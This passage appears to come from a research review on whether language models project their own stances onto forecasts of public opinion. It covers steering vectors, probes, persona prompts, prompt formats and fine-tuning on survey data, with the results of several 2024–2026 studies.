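Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used this method on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to study preferences between tasks, not political opinions. They gave each model two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and the model chose one to carry out. They used many such choices to calculate a score for each of 6,000 tasks, with higher scores for tasks the model tended to choose. They then fitted a probe to predict these scores from the activations at the end of the user's message.

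On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On whole topics left out of the fitting, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe fitted to a separate model's summary of each task's text did worse, so the subject of the task doesn't seem to fully explain these correlations. The probe's predictions also changed with the model's preferences. When the prompt included "you adore cheese", the predicted scores for tasks about cheese rose, and the model chose those tasks more often.

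To steer Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the vector w to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Increasing the strength from −0.06 to 0.06 raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

#### Characters with different preferences

Gilg and colleagues then used persona prompts to give Gemma six other characters, including a mathematician with no patience for vague tasks, a slacker, a contrarian and an evil man who enjoys causing harm. They measured each character's preferences in the same way as the assistant's. The evil character's scores correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so he tended weakly to prefer what the assistant avoided.

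The researchers applied the assistant's probe to activations recorded while Gemma played the evil character. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's preferences at 0.24, whereas the correlation should have been about −0.15 if the probe had simply predicted what the assistant would like. The probe also predicted every other character's preferences better than the assistant's own scores did. Gemma thus seems to use some of the same internal representation of preference whichever character it plays.

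The sharing is only partial, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil character's preferences. Probes were also biased toward the character they were fitted to. In pairs of characters that excluded the assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was fitted to and at 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing. This bias is in the probe, so it does not show that Gemma confuses one character with another.

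The probes' errors did not lean towards the assistant's preferences in particular. After Gilg and colleagues accounted for both characters in each pair, what remained of the predictions resembled the preferences of the mathematician and two other characters about as much as the assistant's. Some researchers suspect that one underlying agent is behind every role a model plays. If that agent were the assistant, the errors should have leaned towards its preferences.

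The clearest result came from steering with the vector fitted to the assistant's choices. It moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to about 95% on average across the six characters, and by at least 81 percentage points for each one. The evil character was prompted to despise harmless tasks, but even he would choose one over a harmful task when the steering favoured it, so the vector is unlikely to merely increase obedience to the persona prompt.

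Qwen did not respond in this way to any of the steering methods Gilg and colleagues tried. They also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to be a sadist, and found that probes barely transferred between this copy and the ordinary assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Fine-tuning alone cannot explain the poor transfer, because a probe fitted to the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B did transfer to copies that other researchers had fine-tuned to have different characters. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may represent several characters' preferences along the same directions, while a larger one uses separate directions. If so, the Gemma result may be weak evidence about the best models of December 2026.

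### Why shared machinery can look like projection

A steering vector might make both a model and the characters it plays favour a policy more because their answers depend on the same internal quantity, which the vector changes. In that case, the model would not have inferred anything about the characters from its own stance. Similarly, turning the dial on a bathroom scale can make everyone who steps on it appear heavier without one person's weight influencing another's. A shared quantity could also explain why fine-tuning by Wu and colleagues changed models' judgements of themselves and of strangers by similar amounts.

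The same direction can register approval of different things depending on the persona a model adopts. Gilg and colleagues read their probe while the models voiced positions on survey questions as a Democrat or a Republican. In Qwen, the side whose statements scored higher on the probe switched with the prompt. The evidence from Gemma is weaker, because the probe separated the two sides clearly under the Democratic prompt but hardly at all under the Republican one.

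All of these characters answered in the first person, whereas a model estimating what percentage of conservatives oppose a tax answers in its ordinary voice. The preference vector may have no effect on that estimate, or it may raise any figure associated with something the model has come to like. A simple extension of the Gemma experiment would describe a person, ask which of two tasks that person would choose, and apply the vector to the tasks as before.

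### Evidence that models keep self and others apart

Research on stories about mistaken characters suggests that language models represent what is true separately from what a character believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral 7B stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor is not looking. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they fitted one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the character believed it.

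Many attention heads carried information about what was true. Most predicted Noor's beliefs no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations along the direction for false statements that the character believes. This raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 33% to 66%, while a push in a random direction left it at 33%. The same intervention lowered accuracy on characters with correct beliefs from 95% to 85%.

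*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes similar results in models that process video. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, interprets the 2024 finding as a distinction between self and other. But the model's "own belief" in these experiments is just what the story states as fact. A model can separate Noor's belief from the contents of the pitcher by tracking who saw what. To separate its own support for redistribution from the public's, it must recall or estimate something that isn't given in a story.

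*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) later traced how Llama 3 70B tracks characters' beliefs in stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model marks characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance and stores the matching marks together at the word for the drink. When asked what a character believes, it uses the marks to look back and fetch the right word.

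Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying activations from a second story into the original. In the original story, the answer was coffee and the other drink was beer. In the second, the characters appeared in a different order and the answer was tea. Copying activations from the middle layers changed the answer to beer, which was not the answer to either story. The activations evidently contained a pointer to a position in the text, which led to beer in the original story. Copying from later layers changed the answer to tea, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

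#### One place for the value, another for whose it is

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) offers a way to reconcile shared and separate representations. The models read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then completed a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the real cup. The researchers searched for the small part of the activations that determined the colour in the answer about Anna. In three models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, changing that part affected the answer about reality 87% to 95% as much as it affected the answer about Anna. The models seem to store a colour in the same way whether it is real or only believed.

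The difference was in a set of activations at the question itself. Copying one part of these made a model answer from Anna's belief, and copying another made it answer from reality. Each part produced its own kind of answer every time, but had at most 28% of that effect when the researchers used it to produce the other kind. When the question didn't indicate whose view to answer from, as in "The cup is", the models usually answered with the real colour.

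If opinions work in the same way, which nobody has shown, the effect of steering would depend on which part of the process the researcher changes. Steering the stored value would shift the model's own answer and its account of other people's views together. Steering the part that selects a perspective could make the model give its own answer to a question about somebody else, which would be much closer to what people ordinarily mean by projection. The default towards reality suggests looking for this effect in vaguely worded questions about "people", where the model might default to its own stance.

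A model may use general mechanisms, rather than ones specialised for other minds, to separate its own answer from its prediction of someone else's. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports attention heads in Qwen2.5 14B that respond when any representation, whether an outdated photograph or a person's mistaken belief, differs from the current state of the world. A model may therefore handle "what Noor believes" much as it handles "what the old photo shows". Sahin and colleagues leave open whether some additional machinery deals only with beliefs.

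### Directions for agreement, party and role

Several 2026 studies locate something closer to a stance than to a choice between tasks. In *Advising or Convincing*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made models pick sides on 220 contested questions, from student debt to whether to stand up as soon as a plane lands. In new conversations, a user leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking the question through. The researchers calculated the difference between a model's average activations when it agreed with the user's side and when it disagreed. They then shifted the model's activations along this direction, against the side it had picked.

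Steering the activations reversed the replies of two of the three models. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive scores favour the model's own side, Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 1.29 to −1.76. Ministral 14B also switched sides, while Muse Glimmer 30B's score barely changed. The same steering had almost no effect when the models were told to write the best case for an assigned side, and all three still argued for that side.

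Pradhan and colleagues did not ask for forecasts, but their result suggests two possible outcomes. A model's stance may affect its forecasts if it treats them more like advice, but may have no influence if it treats them like assigned arguments, even though the activations contain the stance. A strong steering effect on the model's own replies cannot show which is right.

In their controls, a random push had almost no effect, as hoped. But removing the agreement direction from the activations also left the replies unchanged, perhaps because the models store the same information in several places. So if a researcher removed a stance direction and the forecasts didn't change, the stance might still have played a part in them.

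Another drawback of the agreement direction is that it represents agreement with whichever side the prompt presents, not support for a particular policy, and a neutral request for a percentage presents no side. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar direction, meant to stop a model from flattering users. Steering with it also made the model less willing to affirm that the earth is round, although the activations distinguished flattering agreement from factual agreement. Such steering might therefore lower a forecast of public support only because the model had become less willing to affirm anything.

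#### A partisan direction

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look directly for party affiliation in a model's activations. Given one tweet from each party, a probe on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B would correctly tell which was which 94.5% of the time. Tam then pushed the activations towards one party or the other while the model finished sentences such as "Medicare for All would". Pushing left produced praise for a fairer and more effective system, while pushing right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers".

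Tam found this direction using other people's tweets, but steering along it also changed what the model wrote with no role assigned. That fits the idea that a model uses some of the same machinery for its own views and other people's. The steered model also attributed opinions to real politicians and experts by inventing quotations from them, but this falls short of evidence for projection. When Tam steered the model to the right on Medicare, it made up a quotation from a Republican congressman, who is already on that side. If the model were projecting its own stance, it should also have made Democrats sound more conservative. The steering may have only changed whom the model quoted.

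*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the outputs of selected attention heads can shift models' own political answers in several languages. Neither this paper nor Tam measured forecasts of public opinion.

#### The assistant and user roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents its default assistant character rather than a particular opinion. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, from debugger to ghost, and again as themselves. The axis is the average of the activations for the default answers minus the average for the roles. Shifting a model's activations away from the assistant end made it take on roles more fully. For example, a model told to be a lawyer became more likely to stop mentioning that it was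 a language model. Shifting them further gave the model's answers a mystical or theatrical style.

These experiments tested how models behave in a role, not what they predict about others. But the axis could help locate the source of errors in simulated survey answers. If the assistant's stance is affecting a persona's answers, steering the model moderately away from the assistant should bring those answers closer to the ones given by real people with the same description.

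*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using behaviour instead of opinions. The researchers had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations once as the user and once as the assistant, and used the difference in activations as a "user" direction. The model then read 735 real conversations and predicted, turn by turn, whether the user would give up. Models playing users tend to stay polite and carry on, even though real users often give up.

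With the strongest steering, the model predicted that the user would quit in 67% of conversations, up from 48%. Its predictions of when the user would quit hardly improved. It named the exact turn in 4.4% of conversations without steering, 5.9% at medium strength and 4.4% at full strength. When the same model played a struggling maths student, steering brought some behaviours closer to those of real students and exaggerated others.

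| Share of the student's messages containing | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| An expression of doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |

Strong steering also weakened the traits that the prompt gave to individual students. It pushed the model towards a general picture of a user rather than the particular student described. Steering a model away from the assistant persona could similarly make simulated voters sound less like a chatbot without making their opinions more accurate.

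### Steering what a model claims about itself

The study closest to a test of projection is about minds rather than politics. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of three small models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, that makes the models agree more strongly that they are conscious. The models rated how far they and various other things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10, with and without steering along this direction. The last column of the table shows the change in each rating divided by the change in the model's rating of itself.

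| What the models rated | No steering | Steering | Change | Relative to self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 2.17 | 7.04 | 4.87 | |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 4.54 | 93% |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 4.94 | 101% |
| Nature other than animals | 2.26 | 6.99 | 4.73 | 97% |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 3.50 | 72% |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | 0.11 | 2% |

At first sight, the models applied their new description of themselves to everything except humans, presumably because they had enough information about humans not to. Kim and colleagues also found that steering did not make the models worse at tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. They conclude that this ability is independent of how the models describe their own minds.

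Steering may simply have pushed every answer towards about 7, whatever the question, which would produce nearly the same table. All the ratings after steering lie between 6.8 and 7.6. Humans would then be an exception only because their rating was already 7.00 before steering.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) supports this suspicion. It steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B along the same kind of direction and asked them about both mental attributes and plainly false ones unrelated to minds, such as holding a passport. In Qwen, the difference between steering forwards and backwards was 3.5 points for mental attributes and 3.4 for the false ones, on a scale from 0 to 9. Accuracy on general knowledge did not change, so a standard test of competence would have missed the problem. The direction seems to make a model affirm almost any attribute. The examples that define it are nearly all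 about mental attributes, so they cannot separate the idea of being conscious from a general tendency to say "yes".

### Steering a stance and asking for forecasts

Kim and colleagues also gave their models questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. One question was whether there is life after death, with answers scored from −1 for a firm "no" to 1 for a firm "yes". Steering moved the models' average answer from −0.73 to 0.53, compared with an American average of 0.61. The models were giving their own answers, but the question would also suit a test of projection well, because the unsteered models disagreed with most of the public. A researcher could apply the same steering and ask the models what percentage of American adults believe in life after death.

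The result would mean little without forecasts unrelated to the belief for comparison. Suppose steering raises a model's own agreement from 20% to 80% of runs, and its forecast of public agreement from 50% to 59%. The forecast appears to shift by 15% as much as the model's own agreement (9 points against 60). But if the same steering also raises the model's estimates of how many adults hold a passport or own a bicycle by 6 points on average, only 3 of the 9 points are specific to the belief, and the figure drops to 5%. Steering along random directions would probably not reveal this problem. Steering along a direction for saying "yes", found from questions unrelated to the belief, would be a much stricter control.

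Fluency matters because a damaged model may give no percentage or default to 50%. In Pradhan and colleagues' experiment, about half of Ministral's replies to users were garbled at full strength, and the researchers had to exclude them. At half strength, 96% were usable and still moved in the same direction. Excluding broken replies can bias a comparison if some answers break more easily than others, so researchers should report the share of usable forecasts with every result. They should also choose the strength using only the model's own answers, before they see any forecasts. Gilg and colleagues chose their maximum of 0.06 after looking at the results, which matters less for a 90-point swing than it would for a 3-point shift.

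Even if steering causes a specific shift in the model's forecasts and they remain fluent, the shift could come from a quantity that affects both the forecasts and the model's answers about its own stance. Comparing forecasts for different groups would help a little. If the model uses its own stance as evidence about others, steering should shift its forecasts most for the populations it knows least about, such as adults in a country with few polls. But uncertain forecasts may also be easier to shift, whatever the cause.

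Steele and colleagues' approach is a better way to tell the two apart. A researcher could search separately for the parts of the activations that control the model's own answer and its forecast, then change each in turn. If each change shifted both answers equally, the answers would probably depend on something shared. If changing the stance shifted the forecast, but not the reverse, the model's own view would be influencing the views it attributes to others.

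## Prompts, answer formats and training meant to separate the two

Most people who want to estimate public opinion cannot steer a model's activations, but they can reword the question, ask for a different kind of answer, or give the model more information. Developers can also train a model to forecast better. Any of these might weaken the influence of the model's own stance, but researchers have mostly judged them by accuracy, and a forecast can become more accurate without that influence getting weaker.

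### Asking for a forecast instead of a role

A model given a persona prompt answers in the first person, as it does when asked for its own view. When asked for a third-person forecast, it predicts a fact about somebody else. If post-training mainly shaped what a model says as "I", its own stance should affect its forecasts less than its persona answers.

Wedgwood and colleagues compared persona prompts with forecast prompts on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of language and country. For Jordan, the persona prompt was "Answer as if you are from Jordan", and the forecast prompt was "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" They treated the model's answer to the question in English, with no country mentioned, as its own opinion.

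They then calculated two measures. If B is this baseline answer, R is the answer to a country prompt, H is the distribution of real answers in that country, and d is a distance between 0 and 1, then:

shift = d(R, B)

gain in fit = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

The shift is how far the prompt moved the model's answer from its own. The gain is how much closer the answer came to those of people in that country. When the answer options have a natural order, the distance is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps.

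Suppose 10% of people choose the first of four options, 20% the second, 40% the third and 30% the fourth. A model whose own answer is the first option is on average 1.9 steps from people's answers, which is a distance of 0.63 when divided by the scale's three steps. If the country prompt moves the model to the third option, a shift of 0.67, the distance falls to 0.23, a gain of 0.40. Moving it to the fourth option would raise the shift to 1 but reduce the gain to 0.27, because the model would have moved past most people's answers. No single answer could reduce the distance to zero, because people disagree.

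| Model | Shift, persona → forecast | Gain in fit, persona → forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 → 0.261 | 0.031 → 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.192 → 0.209 | 0.019 → 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.216 → 0.238 | 0.059 → 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.216 → 0.255 | 0.020 → 0.034 |

The forecast wording moved all four models further from their own answers and brought three of them closer to real people's answers. It more than doubled GPT-5.4's gain, but the model still closed only about a fifth of its original distance from the survey results. Claude moved a little further from its own answers but got no closer to people's.

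The gain can never exceed the shift, so the ratio of gain to shift roughly measures how much of the shift was useful. For GPT-5.4, the ratio was 28% with the forecast wording and 16% with the persona. For Claude, it was about 10% with both.

The gains came mostly from large and well-known differences between countries. GPT-5.4's forecasts improved most on questions about religion and science, by 0.187, and three of the four models did best on Jordan. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4's gains were between 0.010 and 0.025, and Qwen's forecasts fitted worse than its own answers. A model can make a large gain just by knowing that Jordanians are more religious than the average writer of English text. Such a gain is little evidence of whether a model's stance affects finer judgements, such as how far Canadians trust their institutions.

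We would expect a larger shift if the forecast wording reduced projection, but a stronger national stereotype would also produce one. The direction of the remaining errors would help distinguish these explanations. A forecast that falls between the model's own answer and the public's suggests a pull from the model's stance, while one that overshoots the public's answer suggests a stereotype. Wedgwood and colleagues did not sort the errors this way or change any model's stance.

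Their prompts also had a flaw that may have hidden some of the benefit. Every prompt, including the forecast, ended with an instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view" if unsure. So a model with little idea of what Jordanians think was told to fall back on its own opinion, which a forecast prompt should prevent. Asking for the option that best matches the other person's view would be a cleaner test.

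### Asking for percentages instead of an answer

A researcher can get a model's estimate of a group's opinions in two formats. They can ask the model to write a percentage for each option (a verbalized distribution), or ask it for a single answer and read its next-word probabilities (the log-probability distribution). In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared the two formats on the World Values Survey, using Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B. When they asked about a particular country, the two formats favoured different answers on 37% of questions.

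Liu and colleagues call the percentages the model's "knowledge" and the next-word probabilities its "behaviour". Both measure opinions the model attributes to a group, because the researchers obtained the probabilities by asking the model to simulate an answer from, for example, a typical respondent from Mongolia. The 37% is therefore a disagreement between two descriptions of the same group, not between the group's views and the model's own. The version without a country also asked the model to simulate an answer, so it isn't a clean measure of the model's own stance either.

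The percentages matched real opinion more closely than the probabilities did, scoring 0.843 to 0.875 compared with 0.765 to 0.804, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But they were hardly better at identifying the most popular answer. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, Qwen reached 0.809 with percentages and 0.799 with probabilities, while Llama did slightly better with probabilities.

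Most of the advantage came from how widely the models spread their answers. Entropy measures this spread on a scale from 0, when everything falls on one option, to 1, when all options are equally likely. Real answers averaged 0.77. The models' percentages were somewhat too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and their probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

A model can score well by giving nearly equal percentages to every answer, even if it knows little about people's views. When the prompt named no country, OLMo's percentages fitted Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions, although the model had read almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options. If a prompt meant to reduce projection makes a model hedge towards equal percentages, it will weaken the influence of the model's stance and may also improve its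 score, without giving it any better idea of what people think.

To test whether either format is closer to the model's stance, researchers could also ask each model for its own view, with no mention of simulating anyone, and compare it with the two formats' answers on the questions where they disagree. If the model's own view matched the next-word probabilities much more often than the percentages, that would be a reason to prefer percentages for predicting other people's views, though the evidence would still be only a correlation.

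Liu and colleagues wanted the two formats to agree, so they combined them:

combined = w × log-probability distribution + (1 − w) × verbalized distribution

They chose the weight w so that the combined distribution would usually favour the answer the model would actually give. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, it did so 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the percentages alone, but the average distance from real opinion rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. That trade-off may suit someone who needs to know how a simulated respondent will behave. Someone estimating public opinion would lose accuracy, and if the next-word probabilities contain more of the model's stance, mixing them in would reintroduce some of that stance.

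The choice of target, individual answers or their overall distribution, can matter as much as the choice of format. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompt changes can improve agreement with individuals' answers while making the overall distribution less accurate.

### Supplying reasons and asking for reasoning

A model might rely less on its own choice if it considered why other people would choose differently. Choi and colleagues tested this in their second study by repeating their experiment with the four Stanford stories, sometimes inserting a short paragraph of reasons, in the model's own voice, between the choice and the request for an estimate. The reasons supported either the option the model had "chosen" or the other one.

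For the supermarket story, the reasons for signing the release included supporting a local business, and the reasons against included privacy. The first three columns of numbers in the table give the gap in percentage points.

| Model | No reasons | Reasons for the chosen option | Reasons for the other option | Part due to the choice | Part due to the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.3 | 20.0 | −9.5 | 5 | 15 |
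| Claude 3 Opus | 25.5 | 29.0 | −29.5 | 0 | 29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.0 | 20.0 | −3.3 | 8 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5 | 47.9 | −33.0 | 7 | 40 |

Choi and colleagues concluded that opposing reasons can reduce the false consensus effect, but Claude's gap reversed and became slightly larger. Claude now expected more students to sign when it had "refused" and then argued for signing than when it had "signed" and then argued against it.

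The last two columns separate the effect of the choice from the effect of the reasons, assuming the two add up. The gap with supporting reasons is then the effect of the choice plus the effect of the reasons, and the gap with opposing reasons is the effect of the choice minus the effect of the reasons. Half the sum of the two gaps gives the effect of the choice, and half the difference gives the effect of the reasons. For Claude, the choice contributed almost nothing once a paragraph of argument followed it, while the reasons contributed 29 points, even though they contained no more information about students than the choice did. Reasons on both sides might cancel out, but only if the model found them equally persuasive.

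Choi and colleagues also tried adding an irrelevant paragraph about unicorns to the prompt. It raised GPT-4's gap on the supermarket story from 8.3 to 19.5 points and cut Claude's gap on the term-paper story from 20.0 points to zero. A change of 10 or 20 points after some other addition to the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the addition's content mattered. Tests of new prompts should include irrelevant text of the same length for comparison.

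#### Letting the model reason for itself

Choi and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned about their estimates. They asked for an estimate alone, an estimate with an explanation, step-by-step reasoning (*chain-of-thought*), or reasoning that the model then had to reread and revise, which they call *reflection*.

The results varied widely. Chain-of-thought cut GPT-4's gap on the space story from 20.0 points to 0.3, but moved its gap on the term paper from 0.3 to −20.0. Reflection raised GPT-4's gap on the supermarket story from 8.3 to 24.5 and moved Claude's gap on the traffic ticket from zero to −48.8. After reflection, Claude expected far fewer students to pay the fine when it had "chosen" to pay than when it had "chosen" to contest.

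The table averages all 16 combinations of model and story in two ways.

| Request | Average gap | Average size of gap, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Estimate with explanation | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Reflection | 3.3 | 14.9 |

Reflection made the assigned choice more influential than it was with no reasoning, when gaps are measured by absolute size. Its ordinary average is nearly as good as chain-of-thought's only because large positive and negative gaps cancel out. A negative gap still means that the forecast depends on the assigned choice, as with the politicians who responded to a warning about projection by assuming that voters disagreed with them.

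Chain-of-thought reduced the average influence of the choice by about 40%, and a better procedure might have reduced it further. The prompts in the paper's appendix show that the model gave a quick estimate before it was asked to think step by step. That estimate stayed in the conversation, where it could anchor the later one. Many current models reason before they give any answer, so results from early 2024 may not apply to them. Choi and colleagues also did not compare the estimates with real students' choices, so a smaller gap in their results does not imply a more accurate forecast.

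### Telling the model to set its preference aside

The most obvious instruction is something like "Ignore your own opinion and estimate what the public thinks," but no published experiment appears to have compared a model's forecasts with and without one. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel included such an instruction when they asked GPT-4 to answer as an average American, and its answers still followed left-wing opinion more steeply than real Americans' answers did. Krueger and Clement explained the bias to human participants and asked them to avoid it, but this did not reliably help.

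Related experiments suggest that telling a model to be neutral does little to reduce its bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes tests with prompts that falsely identified ChatGPT as Gemini and Gemini as ChatGPT. Each model then tended to favour the rival it had been told it was. Adding an instruction to be "neutral", or "neutral and unbiased", weakened this preference slightly in ChatGPT and made no measurable difference in Gemini.

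An instruction to avoid bias can also reduce accuracy. *CogBias* (2026) reports the effect of such instructions on a range of judgement tasks, averaged over three models. Accuracy rose from 44.7% to 51.7% on tasks about favouring one's own group, but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on tasks about overvaluing immediate rewards. The paper suggests that the instructions may interfere with valid rules of thumb. Forecasts on questions nobody has polled could suffer in the same way, because a model that disregards its own stance might lose some useful evidence.

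Giving a model a definite task may work better than warning it. Pradhan and colleagues separately asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to make the best case for each side of a contested question. On their scale from −4 to 4, half the difference between the two scores measures how closely the model followed the request, and the average measures the influence of its own side. A model that scored 3 when arguing for its own side and −1 when arguing for the other would have followed the request by 2 points and favoured its own side by 1.

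On average the models followed the request by 3.87 out of a possible 4 points without being told to be neutral, and their own stance had almost no influence. The models' own stance mattered again when a user wanted help thinking a question through. Their replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model disagreed with it and 16% when the model agreed.

This suggests replacing "be neutral" with a task whose answer doesn't depend on the model's opinion, such as estimating the result of a named survey for a given question and year. It is still a guess that forecasts would behave like assigned arguments, because a forecast requires judging how many people accept the arguments, and making a case for a policy does not. Prompts should probably never ask a model to state its own view first so that it can put it aside, because this places the model's choice in the conversation,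 the condition under which Choi and colleagues found their gaps.

### When training makes other views harder to reach

Instructions to answer from another point of view only work if the model can still tell what that point of view implies. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether one-sided training damages this ability. Each question was about an everyday decision and had two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of six such differences.

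The copies soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. Dierking and colleagues call this *default collapse*. It need not affect how the model describes other people's views, since a person can hold firm views and still describe opposing ones correctly.

To check, they described a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and told the model to follow it even if it conflicted with what the model would otherwise recommend. A question counted as a success only if the model gave the fitting answer under each of two opposing principles. A model that ignored the instruction would therefore score zero, not 50%. The original models did well, but as training continued, they increasingly chose the trained answer whichever principle they were told to follow. Other common training methods had the same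 effect.

Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models could no longer recognise the other side's answer, or could recognise it but would not give it, by asking them to identify which answer expressed the described principle. On most of the questions where the instruction had failed, the models also failed to identify the right answer. This is close to an error in attributed opinion, because a model trained towards individualism could no longer identify which answer a collectivist would give.

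The loss may partly reflect a habit learned from the format. Both the training and these tests used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers scored only the first token of each answer. A copy trained to pick the individualist option thousands of times may pick it again regardless of the question. When the models answered in their own words, some could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing its option, although this ability also declined with more training.

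Dierking and colleagues then trained the damaged copies of Llama 3.1 a little more to identify which answer fitted which side. On new questions, success at both identifying the answers and following the instructions rose from near zero to over 90%. The two kinds of prompt were worded alike, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. The result is still encouraging, because the copies improved their grasp of other views while largely keeping their own trained preference.

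They also propose a training method that controls how often a model expresses each side by default. That would reduce the model's lean but leave any link between its stance and its forecasts in place, so if a later update gave the model a new stance, its forecasts might change too.

### Showing the model real survey answers

Engelmann and Strobel's participants stopped relying on their own choices when they could see what others had chosen. Researchers can do the equivalent for a model by including real survey results in the prompt. Results for the same question would make a forecast unnecessary, so researchers use results for related questions.

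*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* tested this by giving each model five similar questions and the real distribution of the target group's answers to them. The table shows the average distance from real answers on about 500 questions from the Pew Research Center, where lower is better. Guessing that all options are equally popular would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of real people would score about 0.031.

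| Model | No examples | Five real examples | Fine-tuned on surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.166 | 0.094 |

The examples made all four models worse, but on questions from the General Social Survey they helped two models and hurt the other two. The format may partly explain the poor results, because the prompts with examples also required percentages in a strict, machine-readable form. The models are also small or old, and a stronger one might make better use of the same information.

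Information about a person seems to help models predict that person's beliefs slightly better. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) compares predictions based on no information about the person, on demographic facts, and on some of the person's other stances. On politics, accuracy rose from 51.3% with no information to 57.1% with the other stances and 58.0% with demographics. On sports, where demographics are less informative about a person, the other stances helped more, raising accuracy from 47.8% to 54.1%.

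Neither test shows whether real answers weaken the influence of a model's stance. They could weaken it without improving accuracy if the model starts copying the examples instead of relying on its own stance. The examples would then have replaced the stance as an influence, as with Choi and colleagues' inserted reasons, although real survey answers are at least evidence about people.

### Training on survey results

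The last column of the table comes from a more thorough approach. The researchers assembled SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions with the answers of American groups defined by traits such as education and ideology. They used most of it to train adapters that bring each model's next-word probabilities closer to a group's real answers. The training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each question is:

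sum over options of: survey share × log(survey share / model's probability)

This heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to an answer that many people chose. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another favour a policy, and a model that favours it gives "favour" a probability of 90% for both groups. Its penalty is 0.31 for the first group and 0.75 for the second. The penalty for repeating its own stance is therefore largest on the groups that disagree with it, which is a good reason to expect this training to reduce projection.

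The training improved accuracy. Llama 3 70B's distance from real answers fell by about a third, from 0.138 to 0.094, and by 40% on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The improvement extended to age groups absent from the training data. Llama 2 7B closed about 45% of the gap between its original error and the human sampling error for these groups, nearly the same share as for groups it had trained on.

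The researchers also checked whether the model was adapting to each group or had only moved closer to Americans in general. They compared Llama 2 7B's predictions for one education group with the real answers of every other education group. Before training, the predictions for a group fitted that group no better than the rest. After training, the fit worsened as the difference in education increased, as it does when real groups are compared. A model that repeated one stance for everybody could not produce this pattern.

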